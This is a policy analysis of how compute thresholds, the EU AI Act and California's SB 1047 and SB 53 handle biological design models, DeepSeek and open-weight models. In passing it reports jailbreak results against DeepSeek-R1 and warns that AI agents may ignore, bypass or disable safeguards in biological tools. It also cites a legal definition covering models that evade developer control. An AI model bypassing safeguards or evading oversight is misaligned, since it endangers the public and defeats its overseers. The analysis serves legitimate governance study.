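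Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven broad stages, from intention to release, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They stress that these ratings are subjective and that no experiment supports them. Their scheme also puts some of the largest practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, getting access to a laboratory and avoiding detection, into a single stage. Help with several stages may matter little if another remains very hard. But they cite earlier mathematical work suggesting that making several steps easier raises the overall chance of success, even if no single tool is sufficient on its own.

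EvolutionaryScale altered the open version of ESM3, the one Qureshi and colleagues chose, to make it safer. Hayes et al. removed 10.6 million protein sequences from its training data, mainly from viruses and from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. They also removed about 14% of the function keywords so that users could not ask for proteins associated with viruses or toxins. Outside scientists who reviewed the release agreed unanimously that its benefits greatly outweighed the risks. EvolutionaryScale consulted them and limited the model voluntarily, since no EU rule required either step.

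The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published in September 2025, compares tools more systematically. It rates them by their misuse-relevant abilities, maturity and ease of access, according to Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*. Training compute is not one of these criteria, so a small tool that anyone can download might rank above a large one behind an online service. The index does not name the tools that reached its final stage of assessment. The omission is understandable, because a public ranking could help someone choose a tool to misuse, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the ratings or using them to decide which models a law should cover.

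Peppin and colleagues' conclusion deserves less weight now than when it appeared in December 2024, because it concerned the models available before Evo 2 was released. It also rested on the same thin research that they criticised. Weak evidence of danger does not show that these models are safe, but it is a good reason to begin with duties to test and report, which are a fairly small burden if a model turns out to be harmless, and to leave bans or licences until the evidence is stronger.

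### General agents that operate biological tools

Specialised tools have usually been hard for non-specialists to use, because a user has to know which tool suits the problem, prepare the input in the right format, often at a command line, and interpret results that are not in ordinary language. An article from the University of Cambridge reports exercises in which language models gave general guidance but no detailed weapon instructions. It concludes that AI may not transform the threat but could gradually lower the barriers posed by the need for practical know-how.

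AI agents, general models that can plan and use other software by themselves, could lower these barriers further. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a July brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that an agent and a biological tool may create greater risks together than either does alone. The agent could let people without the relevant training use existing tools. It could also help experts coordinate several tools to get results that would otherwise be impractical. The brief cites work by Jeffrey Lee and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, who found in June 2026 that language-model agents could already do some of the initial work of choosing and operating biological tools.

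The Frontier Model Forum presents the findings in its brief as preliminary, but its members build these agents, so they have no obvious interest in exaggerating this risk. The Forum also warns against relying on safeguards inside the biological tools, since agents may ignore, bypass or disable them.

This resembles Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of two models that become alarming only in combination. When an agent built on a leading chatbot model uses a biological tool, the AI Act requires only the chatbot model's developer to assess biological risks, because that model is classed as having systemic risk. The developer can include the use of outside tools in its tests. If the agent runs on a model below the systemic-risk tier, neither developer has this duty.

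Coverage through the agent also has weaknesses. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, developers have much discretion over how they evaluate biological risks and what they tell the AI Office, so their results are hard to compare. They have also focused on the standard public versions of their models and paid less consistent attention to special access for trusted users, who may include the biologists most likely to connect an agent to specialised tools.

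### A biological threshold, tests, data controls or DNA orders

The simplest alternative would be to copy the American lower compute threshold for biology. At 10^23 FLOP, it would cover the large versions of ESM3 and Evo 2 without requiring regulators to decide whether the models handle language or are general enough. It would miss the version of ESM3 used to design the fluorescent protein. A threshold of 10^22 would include that version, and one of 10^21 would also include the open ESM3 model, but thresholds this low would cover a lot of university research. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, 10^23 operations cost about $70,000, and the final training run of the open model would have cost around $1,900. The EU would also have to amend the Act, because the Commission's power to adjust compute thresholds applies only to general-purpose models.

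Testing what a model can do would assess its danger more directly. ESM3's developers have shown that some relevant abilities can be measured, by comparing the model's predictions about the effects of mutations with laboratory results from 217 datasets, 28 of them on viral proteins. A regulator could require such tests before release and impose further duties only on models that score highly, whatever their compute. The Commission has said it may eventually use benchmarks to decide whether a model is general-purpose, but those would measure breadth rather than particular hazards. Peppin and colleagues' criticism of the research suggests that few biosecurity tests are ready for legal use, and small laboratories might need outside experts to run them.

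Controls on hazardous data take effect earlier, before a model has learned anything dangerous, and can apply to very small models. In the open ESM3 model, filtering the training data lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins from 0.28 to 0.17, about what a simple statistical method achieves with no information about the protein family. The correlation for other proteins hardly changed. The filter had much less effect on structure prediction for viral proteins, where the average score fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that further training may restore some of what a developer removed. Data controls will probably work best for new and sensitive data that few people hold, and can do little about sequences that have been in public databases for years.

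Requirements to screen DNA orders regulate the sale of synthetic DNA rather than AI models. A protein or genome designed on a computer can make someone ill only if it is physically produced, and to do that a laboratory usually orders DNA from a commercial supplier. The supplier can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks work the same way whether the design came from ESM3, a chatbot, a model trained outside the EU or a person working alone, so nobody has to decide what "general-purpose" means.

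Screening is less reliable for new designs unlike anything on the supplier's list. According to the Frontier Model Forum, recent tests showed that upgraded screening software can catch some dangerous sequences that AI has reworked, but suppliers will have to keep improving it as design tools improve. Screening also works only if suppliers take part, and an open letter in June 2026 called for mandatory screening and record-keeping.

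For the open version of ESM3 and for Evo 2, screening is probably the most useful of these measures, because people already have copies that no regulator can recall. Duties on developers matter more for future models. A developer that must assess risks before release can still decide to offer a model only through an online service with safety filters, as EvolutionaryScale did with the two larger versions of ESM3.

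## DeepSeek's models and the limits of a training-compute threshold

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the language model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and R1, a model built on it, a month later. On many tests they performed about as well as the leading American models of the time, although DeepSeek had used far less training compute than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP or the American one of 10^26. Both models write text on almost any subject, so they are clearly general-purpose, which is in doubt for ESM3 and Evo 2. Their training compute is too low to place them in the AI Act's strict tier unless the Commission designates them.

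### A third of the EU threshold

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The usual formula gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This estimate of training compute is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. The two standard ways of estimating compute usually differ by much less than a factor of three, so using the other method would probably not put the estimate above either threshold.

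In DeepSeek's tests, V3 outperformed other open models and did about as well as two closed ones, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The open models it beat included the largest Llama 3.1, which Meta trained with nearly 12 times as much compute. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 is weaker still, yet it took almost twice as much compute as V3. Any training-compute threshold low enough to cover V3 would therefore also cover both of these weaker Llama models.

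Training V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which would cost about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per GPU hour. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, so a competitor starting from nothing would have to spend much more.

### How R1 compared with the leaders

DeepSeek made R1 by using reinforcement learning to train the base version of V3 to write out its working before answering. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, software checked which were right, and the training made attempts like the better ones more likely. In a first version, called R1-Zero, this raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek added worked examples and further rounds of training to produce R1.

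The scores below come from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on the model. At the time, o1 was the leading reasoning model OpenAI had on sale.

| Test | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 16.0% | 39.2% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.9% | 65.0% | 59.1% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (share of human contestants beaten) | 23.6% | 20.3% | 58.7% | 96.6% | 96.3% |
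| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 38.8% | 50.8% | 42.0% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 28.4% | 24.9% | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming but was slightly behind in science and far behind in factual recall. DeepSeek took the o1 scores from OpenAI's own reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China. Two other comparisons suggest that R1's results did not come only from familiar test questions. On the 2025 AIME, held after DeepSeek had trained the model, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%. In late January, R1 also tied for first place with o1 and a Google model in Chatbot Arena's style-corrected ranking, which is based on votes from people who don't know which model wrote each answer.

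The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours, less than 4% of what DeepSeek used for V3. All the work on R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, or about 5%. Epoch AI estimates that an updated R1 from May 2025 used 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP in total, so it would have been well below 10^25 FLOP even if a regulator had counted every stage of training.

### Efficient training, distillation and longer answers

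Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. V3's mixture-of-experts design is one of them, since a model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed about 18 times as many operations to process the same data. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and Kimi K3 a year later. K3 makes roughly 2.5 times better use of training compute than K2, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* in the newsletter genaiassembling.

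Some techniques make training cheaper without reducing the number of operations counted toward a compute threshold. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic for training V3 with 8-bit numbers, which take less time and memory than longer ones, but an 8-bit operation still counts as one operation.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes three ways a company with little compute can compete. It can improve algorithms and data faster than the leaders, copy their innovations, or train on their models' output. The last method is a form of distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on answers from a stronger one, the teacher.

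DeepSeek used distillation to pass R1's abilities to six much smaller models. It trained existing open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 800,000 examples written with R1's help. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam, not far below R1. Even the smallest scored 28.9%, three times GPT-4o's score, though it did worse than GPT-4o on graduate-level science.

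This took very little compute. DeepSeek cut off examples at 32,768 tokens and went through the set two or three times, so the students were trained on at most about 79 billion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter model, that comes to no more than 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP on top of its original training, or less than a six-hundredth of the EU threshold. Under the Act's preamble, generating synthetic training data counts towards a model's total, but producing 800,000 answers takes little compute. Most of the compute went into training the teacher, which the student's total does not include.

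Distillation can also happen by accident. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have indirectly gained some ability from them. DeepSeek says it did not intentionally include these answers.

The third trend is the growing use of computation during inference, when a model runs. In a set of problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, R1 generated an average of 8,793 tokens per problem and solved 61.8% of them, while GPT-4o generated 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. Users can add more computation by running a model many times on the same problem and taking the most common answer, which raised R1's score on AIME 2024 from 79.8% to 86.7%.

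The same method, with 64 attempts per problem, raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Extra computation at inference is therefore a poor substitute for training unless the model has first been trained to use it, as DeepSeek did with R1. But that additional training took only a few percent of the original training effort, and no compute threshold would have captured the resulting improvement.

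Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined the EU threshold, Biden's order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none attached any duty to inference. As an illustration rather than a measurement, Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers at once might require only 10^24 in one that reasons at length. Adding inference to a legal total would also be hard, because whoever runs the model decides how much inference to use, usually after release. If the model is downloadable, that could be anyone.

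### The strongest open-weight models of 2026

By 2026 the best open-weight models came from China. The table lists Epoch AI's estimates of training compute alongside its capability index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and a difference of one or two points on the index means little.

| Model | Released | Training compute, in FLOP | Capability index | Open weights |
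|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | Yes |

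The updated R1 equalled Claude 3.7 Sonnet with about an eighth of the training compute. Kimi K2.5, released five months after GPT-5, came within two points of it with less than a tenth of the compute. Every open model in the table is below the EU threshold and every closed one is above it, including GPT-4, which is by far the weakest.

Newer open models are larger. The model card for *Kimi K3*, whose weights Moonshot AI released in July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active for each token. A model of that size passes 10^25 FLOP at about 16 trillion training tokens. Moonshot AI trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens (*Kimi K2*, 2025), which comes to about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. With the same amount of data, K3 would come to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is within the Commission's allowed estimation error of the threshold. Twice the data would put it far above. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, with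 49 billion active parameters, would need about 34 trillion tokens to pass the threshold.

In November 2026 Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model yet by number of parameters, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Unlike V3 and K2, the strongest open models are probably now near or over the EU threshold. Their developers have improved efficiency but have also used more compute.

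K3 ranked third on the tests of Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models*, 2026). It came second to Claude Fable 5 on a test of office work by AI agents, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the model did better on benchmarks than in practice (*On Kimi K3*). *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that K3 and GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, can do much of the coding that businesses pay Anthropic for.

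Estimates of how far open models trail the leading models vary with the tests used. Epoch AI's index put the average gap at four months in the first part of 2026. For cyberattack skills, the gap was six to seven months in October, when GLM-5.3 was the best open model (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). Britain's AI safety institute had earlier found a gap of four to seven months in the same field, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure deserves more weight because developers cannot tune a model to questions they haven't seen. The same analysis found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since, so that month may give too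 favorable a picture of open models.

### Is compute still a useful first filter?

Five months before V3 appeared, Sara Hooker called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024). At the time, she led the research arm of Cohere, which makes language models for businesses. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. No model then in use met the threshold in Biden's order, and she took this as a sign that the government was more concerned with speculative future dangers than with the harms of existing systems.

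Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the proposal for developer-based rules with Ramakrishnan, made an economic argument in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an article in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Compute is a cost, and companies try to reduce their costs. A law that regulates banks by size at least uses a measure that most banks want to increase, whereas a compute threshold gives developers one more reason to use less compute.

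Ball thought that regulators would face two bad options. They could keep raising the threshold to match the leading companies' compute, but it would then cover only the few big companies that already test their models, while smaller ones soon reached the same ability with less compute. Or they could leave the threshold alone and gradually bring much of the industry under supervision. Ball preferred to rely on existing law and voluntary testing standards, although he would have accepted reporting requirements for the very largest models. Krywko (2026) notes in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Ball has since joined OpenAI.

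Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a late-2024 reply to such critics, defends a narrower use of compute. It argues that the next generation of models may bring new dangers, such as real help for an amateur trying to make a biological weapon. These abilities will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, so the government should have those models tested and impose restrictions only if the tests find dangerous abilities. Without such a filter, every start-up would have to pay for expensive tests on models that almost certainly pose no danger. Other filters, such as the number of users, are less closely related to ability. The article concedes that compute does not help with sexual deepfakes or racial bias, and it leaves open what to do once dangerous abilities spread to smaller models.

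As Hooker predicted, the relationship between training compute and capability has changed. In 2025 and 2026, models trained with 4 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP far surpassed GPT-4 and came close to matching models trained with ten times as much compute. Compute is a rough guide to capability even among the leading models. If Epoch AI's speculative figures are even roughly right, xAI used several times more compute for Grok 4 than OpenAI did for GPT-5 and got a slightly weaker model.

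Ball's account of incentives fits companies short of chips better than the leaders. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cites American export controls as one reason for DeepSeek's ingenuity, and there is little sign that the company was trying to stay under a legal threshold. Companies with plenty of chips used their efficiency gains to build stronger models and kept increasing their compute. The first known model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

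The expected growth in the number of models above the EU's threshold supports Ball's warning about fixed thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Many of those models will be well behind the leaders by then, and some efficient models below the threshold will outperform them.

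The claim that the frontier reaches new abilities first has held up well, since the best open models are still some months behind by every measure of the gap. But smaller models follow quickly. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models from a year or less earlier. A compute threshold can therefore still give a government early warning of a dangerous ability, provided the leading models remain above it, but the warning may come only months before anyone can download a model that has the same ability. In October 2026, Epoch AI's researchers reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

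No one yet knows whether thresholds fail to reduce risk, as Hooker predicted. Trump revoked the American threshold before it had been in use for long, and the Commission could not enforce the EU's duties until August 2026. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper based on Hooker's essay, proposes thresholds that change over time, clearer rules for counting operations, and other measures alongside compute. Transformer also proposes counting inference or adding models of similar ability. Ansari reviews the debate and concludes that compute is useful for initial screening but is not a sufficient basis for regulation by itself. That seems right, and it matches the narrow role that Heim and Koessler originally wanted for compute.

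### The EU's partial repairs

Under the Commission's one-third rule for modified models, a company that retrained V3 would normally become the provider of a new model only if the retraining used more than about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or some 930,000 chip-hours at the rate DeepSeek achieved. The rule is useful after very heavy retraining because it makes somebody responsible for the result.

The one-third rule would not have applied to the step from V3 to R1, which took only about a sixth of the chip-hours needed to trigger it. A different company doing the same work would not have become a provider under the rule, even though it would have created one of the best reasoning models in the world. Distillation uses an even smaller share of the triggering amount. Training the 70-billion-parameter student took at most 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is under 2% of that amount if its base model took about as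 much compute as the Llama 3.1 of the same size. Lowering the fraction from a third to a twentieth might have covered R1, but it would also have covered companies that retrain a model for a harmless purpose, such as handling insurance claims. A rule that compared the model's abilities before and after the change would separate these cases better, but it would require more testing.

Models with systemic risk also lose the open-source exemption, so if training Kimi K3 took more than 10^25 FLOP, Moonshot AI cannot avoid the strict tier's duties by publishing the weights. But V3 and R1 are below the threshold, and DeepSeek released R1 under a standard open licence. If R1 meets the exemption's other conditions, DeepSeek has only the lighter open-source duties for that model, which do not include adversarial testing.

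DeepSeek ran such tests anyway, and the results show why the duty matters. When the company combined harmful questions with prompts designed to defeat safeguards, R1 gave unsafe answers 86% of the time, compared with 30% for GPT-4o and 12% for o1. A separate filtering system cut R1's rate to about 4%, but people who download the model can run it without the filter.

Both repairs depend on compute, so they can miss the same models as the threshold itself. The Act could also cover a model like R1 on the basis of capability, which is the legal condition for the strict tier. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that Article 51 allows indicators and benchmarks to establish capability. The Commission could also designate V3 or R1. In January 2025, there was a good case that R1 matched the most advanced models, as the Act requires, but a model can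 quickly fall behind them. Five days after the rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored eight points higher on Epoch AI's index than even the updated R1.

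## California's frontier laws: from the vetoed bill of 2024 to the act of 2025

California's legislature passed a bill on frontier models in August 2024, four months before DeepSeek released V3. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, partly because he thought it regulated the wrong thing. A milder bill that regulated almost the same thing became law on 29 September 2025.

### Compute and cost in SB 1047

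State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the vetoed bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The California Legislature's final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. A model had to meet both conditions, although Fenwick described them as alternatives.

The cost condition was probably the harder one to meet from the start. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, $100 million paid for about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and it would buy more every year as computation became cheaper. Starting in 2027, a state agency would have updated the compute threshold annually, but it could not have changed the $100 million, which would have been adjusted only for inflation. Lowering the compute threshold could therefore never have brought in DeepSeek's V3, whose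 computation cost less than $6 million.

Better algorithms would have widened this gap. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research that found algorithmic progress in language models was equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. An ability that cost $100 million when the law took effect would soon have cost far less. The bill originally included an alternative test for models that could be expected to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That test might have covered some efficient models, but developers would have found it hard to apply before training, and it was not in the final text.

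Unlike the EU's rules for models, SB 1047 did not require a model to be general-purpose. A protein or chemistry model could therefore have qualified, though none was close. Even the larger version of Evo 2 used only about 2% of the compute needed to qualify.

The bill had a separate test for companies that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data). If the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, the result was a new covered model and the company became its developer. The compute figure is 30% of the main threshold, close to the European Commission's later one-third rule.

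Lighter changes produced a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer kept some responsibility. The bill would have required the developer, before releasing a model, to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause a disaster, so a company that published its model's parameters would have had to consider what strangers might do with them. Read literally, the final wording counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would leave out the cheap retraining that people use to remove safeguards. This was probably a drafting error, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* interprets the bill as covering all lighter fine-tuning.

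Developers of covered models had to secure them against theft, be able to shut them down, and write a safety protocol before training began. Before release, they had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Compute and cost therefore determined only which models were covered, while permission to release them depended on the assessment.

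### Newsom's objections

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He was right about the risk from smaller models, as the drug-discovery tool MegaSyn had already shown for specialised models and DeepSeek would soon show for general ones.

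Newsom's objection was not a good reason to leave the largest models alone. The legislature could have added a category for specialised models, as Biden's order had done for biology. Newsom named no such model and did not suggest how to cover one. His worry about false security also applies to any law that deals with only part of a problem, including the dozen or more bills on specific AI risks that he had signed in the previous 30 days.

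Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Instead, he wrote, it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them. The European Commission made much the same argument in 2021. The argument works well for hiring or lending, but it fits the harms in SB 1047 poorly. An ordinary conversation with a general chatbot may be enough to help someone make a pathogen, even if the model is never installed in a high-risk setting such as a hospital or a bank.

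The remark about basic functions was also misleading about who would have had duties under the bill. The bill put duties on the developer of a covered model, not on a restaurant that used it to write menus, because other people could use the same model for something worse. Newsom's objection was stronger for large models that really are harmless. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the final version of SB 1047 gave developers no procedure for contesting a model's covered status, so the developer of a huge and harmless model would still have paid for a safety protocol and annual audits.

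The objections point to different alternatives. To cover small, dangerous models, a law would have to select models by their training data or tested abilities, but to take account of the settings in which models are used, it would have to select uses. Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024) concluded that regulation should focus on systems instead of models. That would address the objection about settings, but it would help with specialised models only if the law applied to them before somebody misused one.

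Finally, Newsom complained that the bill did not rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI and might not keep pace with the technology. SB 1047 did provide for annual updates to the compute thresholds, subject to approval by a new nine-member board. The cost condition, however, was fixed, a weakness that Newsom did not mention.

### The supporters' replies

*Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, summarizes the veto message as a complaint that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". These criticisms are compatible, because a law based on a rough proxy usually misses some cases it should cover and covers some it shouldn't. Wiener made a stronger point when he complained that the governor's office had not offered this input while there was still time to change the bill. He added that the veto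 left the companies with voluntary commitments and no binding restrictions from American policymakers. He called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis, and noted that leading AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, supported it.

The best reply to the point about basic functions is on the bill's campaign site, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, which explains that companies building applications on top of models would have had few or no new duties.

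Other supporters doubted that Newsom meant what he wrote. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz did not believe that the governor had found the bill too narrow, and noted that he had faced heavy lobbying. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, blamed a rich industry's influence. Neither offered direct evidence of Newsom's motives. But he approved a law with a narrower scope the following year, which fits their suspicion better than it fits the veto message.

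A few people considered acting on the veto message. Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* quotes Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, asking whether those worried about extreme risks should join a broader campaign for an omnibus AI bill that included SB 1047. Colorado had already passed a use-based law in May 2024. Wiener instead introduced another frontier-model bill, which required much less of developers.

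### SB 53: frontier models and large developers

After the veto, Newsom commissioned the expert group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, put some of the report's recommendations into law. The act, reproduced in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets out its scope in three steps.

The 2025 act defines a foundation model much as the European Parliament's 2023 text did, as a general model trained on broad data. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A company that has trained or started to train one is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has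 heavier duties. Counting affiliates prevents a rich parent company from avoiding those duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, smaller frontier developer | SB 53, large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Money condition | Training cost above $100 million | None | Annual revenue above $500 million |
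| Must the model be general? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Safety plan | Required, with a duty of reasonable care | Not required | Must publish and follow its own |
| Publication at release | None specific to release | Basic facts, such as intended uses | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days |
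| Civil penalty | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeats | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

Large and smaller frontier developers must both report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so whether smaller ones comply depends mostly on goodwill.

SB 53 uses the term "catastrophic risk" to define what developers must consider, not which models the law covers. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight,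 or evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition is more precise than the "mass casualties" of SB 1047, but it leaves out harms that accumulate. If employers used a frontier model to reject thousands of qualified applicants unfairly, no single incident would meet the definition. It also excludes some cyberattacks that SB 1047 covered. The vetoed bill included attacks on critical infrastructure in which a model gave a person precise instructions, whereas the cyberattack clause of SB 53 applies only if the model acts without meaningful supervision.

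Most of these limits came from bargaining over the bill. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". These changes raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, removed independent audits due to start in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee had added the original revenue threshold to protect small start-ups.

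### Whether SB 53 answered the veto

SB 53 does not cover small, specialised models. It moves further from Newsom's position than SB 1047 did, because SB 1047 could have applied to a specialised model that was large enough, while SB 53 excludes specialised models of any size unless they count as foundation models. In the act's findings, the legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

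The act's coverage does not depend on where a model is used either. Developers have to publish a model's intended uses, but a frontier model sold only for drafting menus has the same status under the act as one sold to hospitals.

SB 53 responds to the complaint about stringent standards. A large developer must describe how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk and then follow that description, but the act does not prescribe the level of safety the developer must reach. Anthropic, an AI company that supported the bill, told the committee that the requirements would formalise what it and many of its competitors were already doing. The act also partly meets Newsom's demand for evidence, because incident reports and published assessments will give the state information it lacked in 2024.

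The governor had objected to what the 2024 bill regulated, but he signed SB 53, which mainly changed the duties. This suggests that in 2024 the burden of the duties mattered more than the choice to regulate models rather than uses. The gap in coverage for small models came from a political bargain at least as much as from the choice to regulate models.

The legislators also made the gap harder to close later. SB 1047 would have let an agency change the compute thresholds by regulation, with instructions to cover models that posed a significant risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change the definitions. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* invited comments on them until the end of May 2026, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

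Under the law, the department must aim for a definition of "frontier model" that applies to foundation models at the frontier of AI development. That goal favours raising the threshold as the leading models improve, and it offers little basis for covering an older or more specialised model that has become dangerous. The department must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the act will apply, and whether outsiders can check. Compute does well on both criteria, whereas developers can't test a model's abilities before training it. Still, the Assembly committee thought the department could recommend criteria based on what models can do.

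### The developer as the object

Ball and Ramakrishnan made the fullest case for regulating developers in their June 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, three months before SB 53 became law. They would use a company's spending on AI research to determine whether the law covers it, then regulate how the company conducts its work as a whole. Techniques such as distillation strengthen their case, because a company that spends billions on AI is easy to identify whichever technique it uses. A developer-based law also needs no rule for when a modified model becomes a new one.

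SB 53 follows this approach in its duties more than in its scope. A large developer's safety framework must cover internal governance, the security of unreleased models and the company's own use of its models, all of which concern conduct. The act's whistleblower protections go further. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, they define some safety incidents by reference to foundation models, with no compute threshold, so an employee of a frontier developer may be protected when warning about one of its smaller models.

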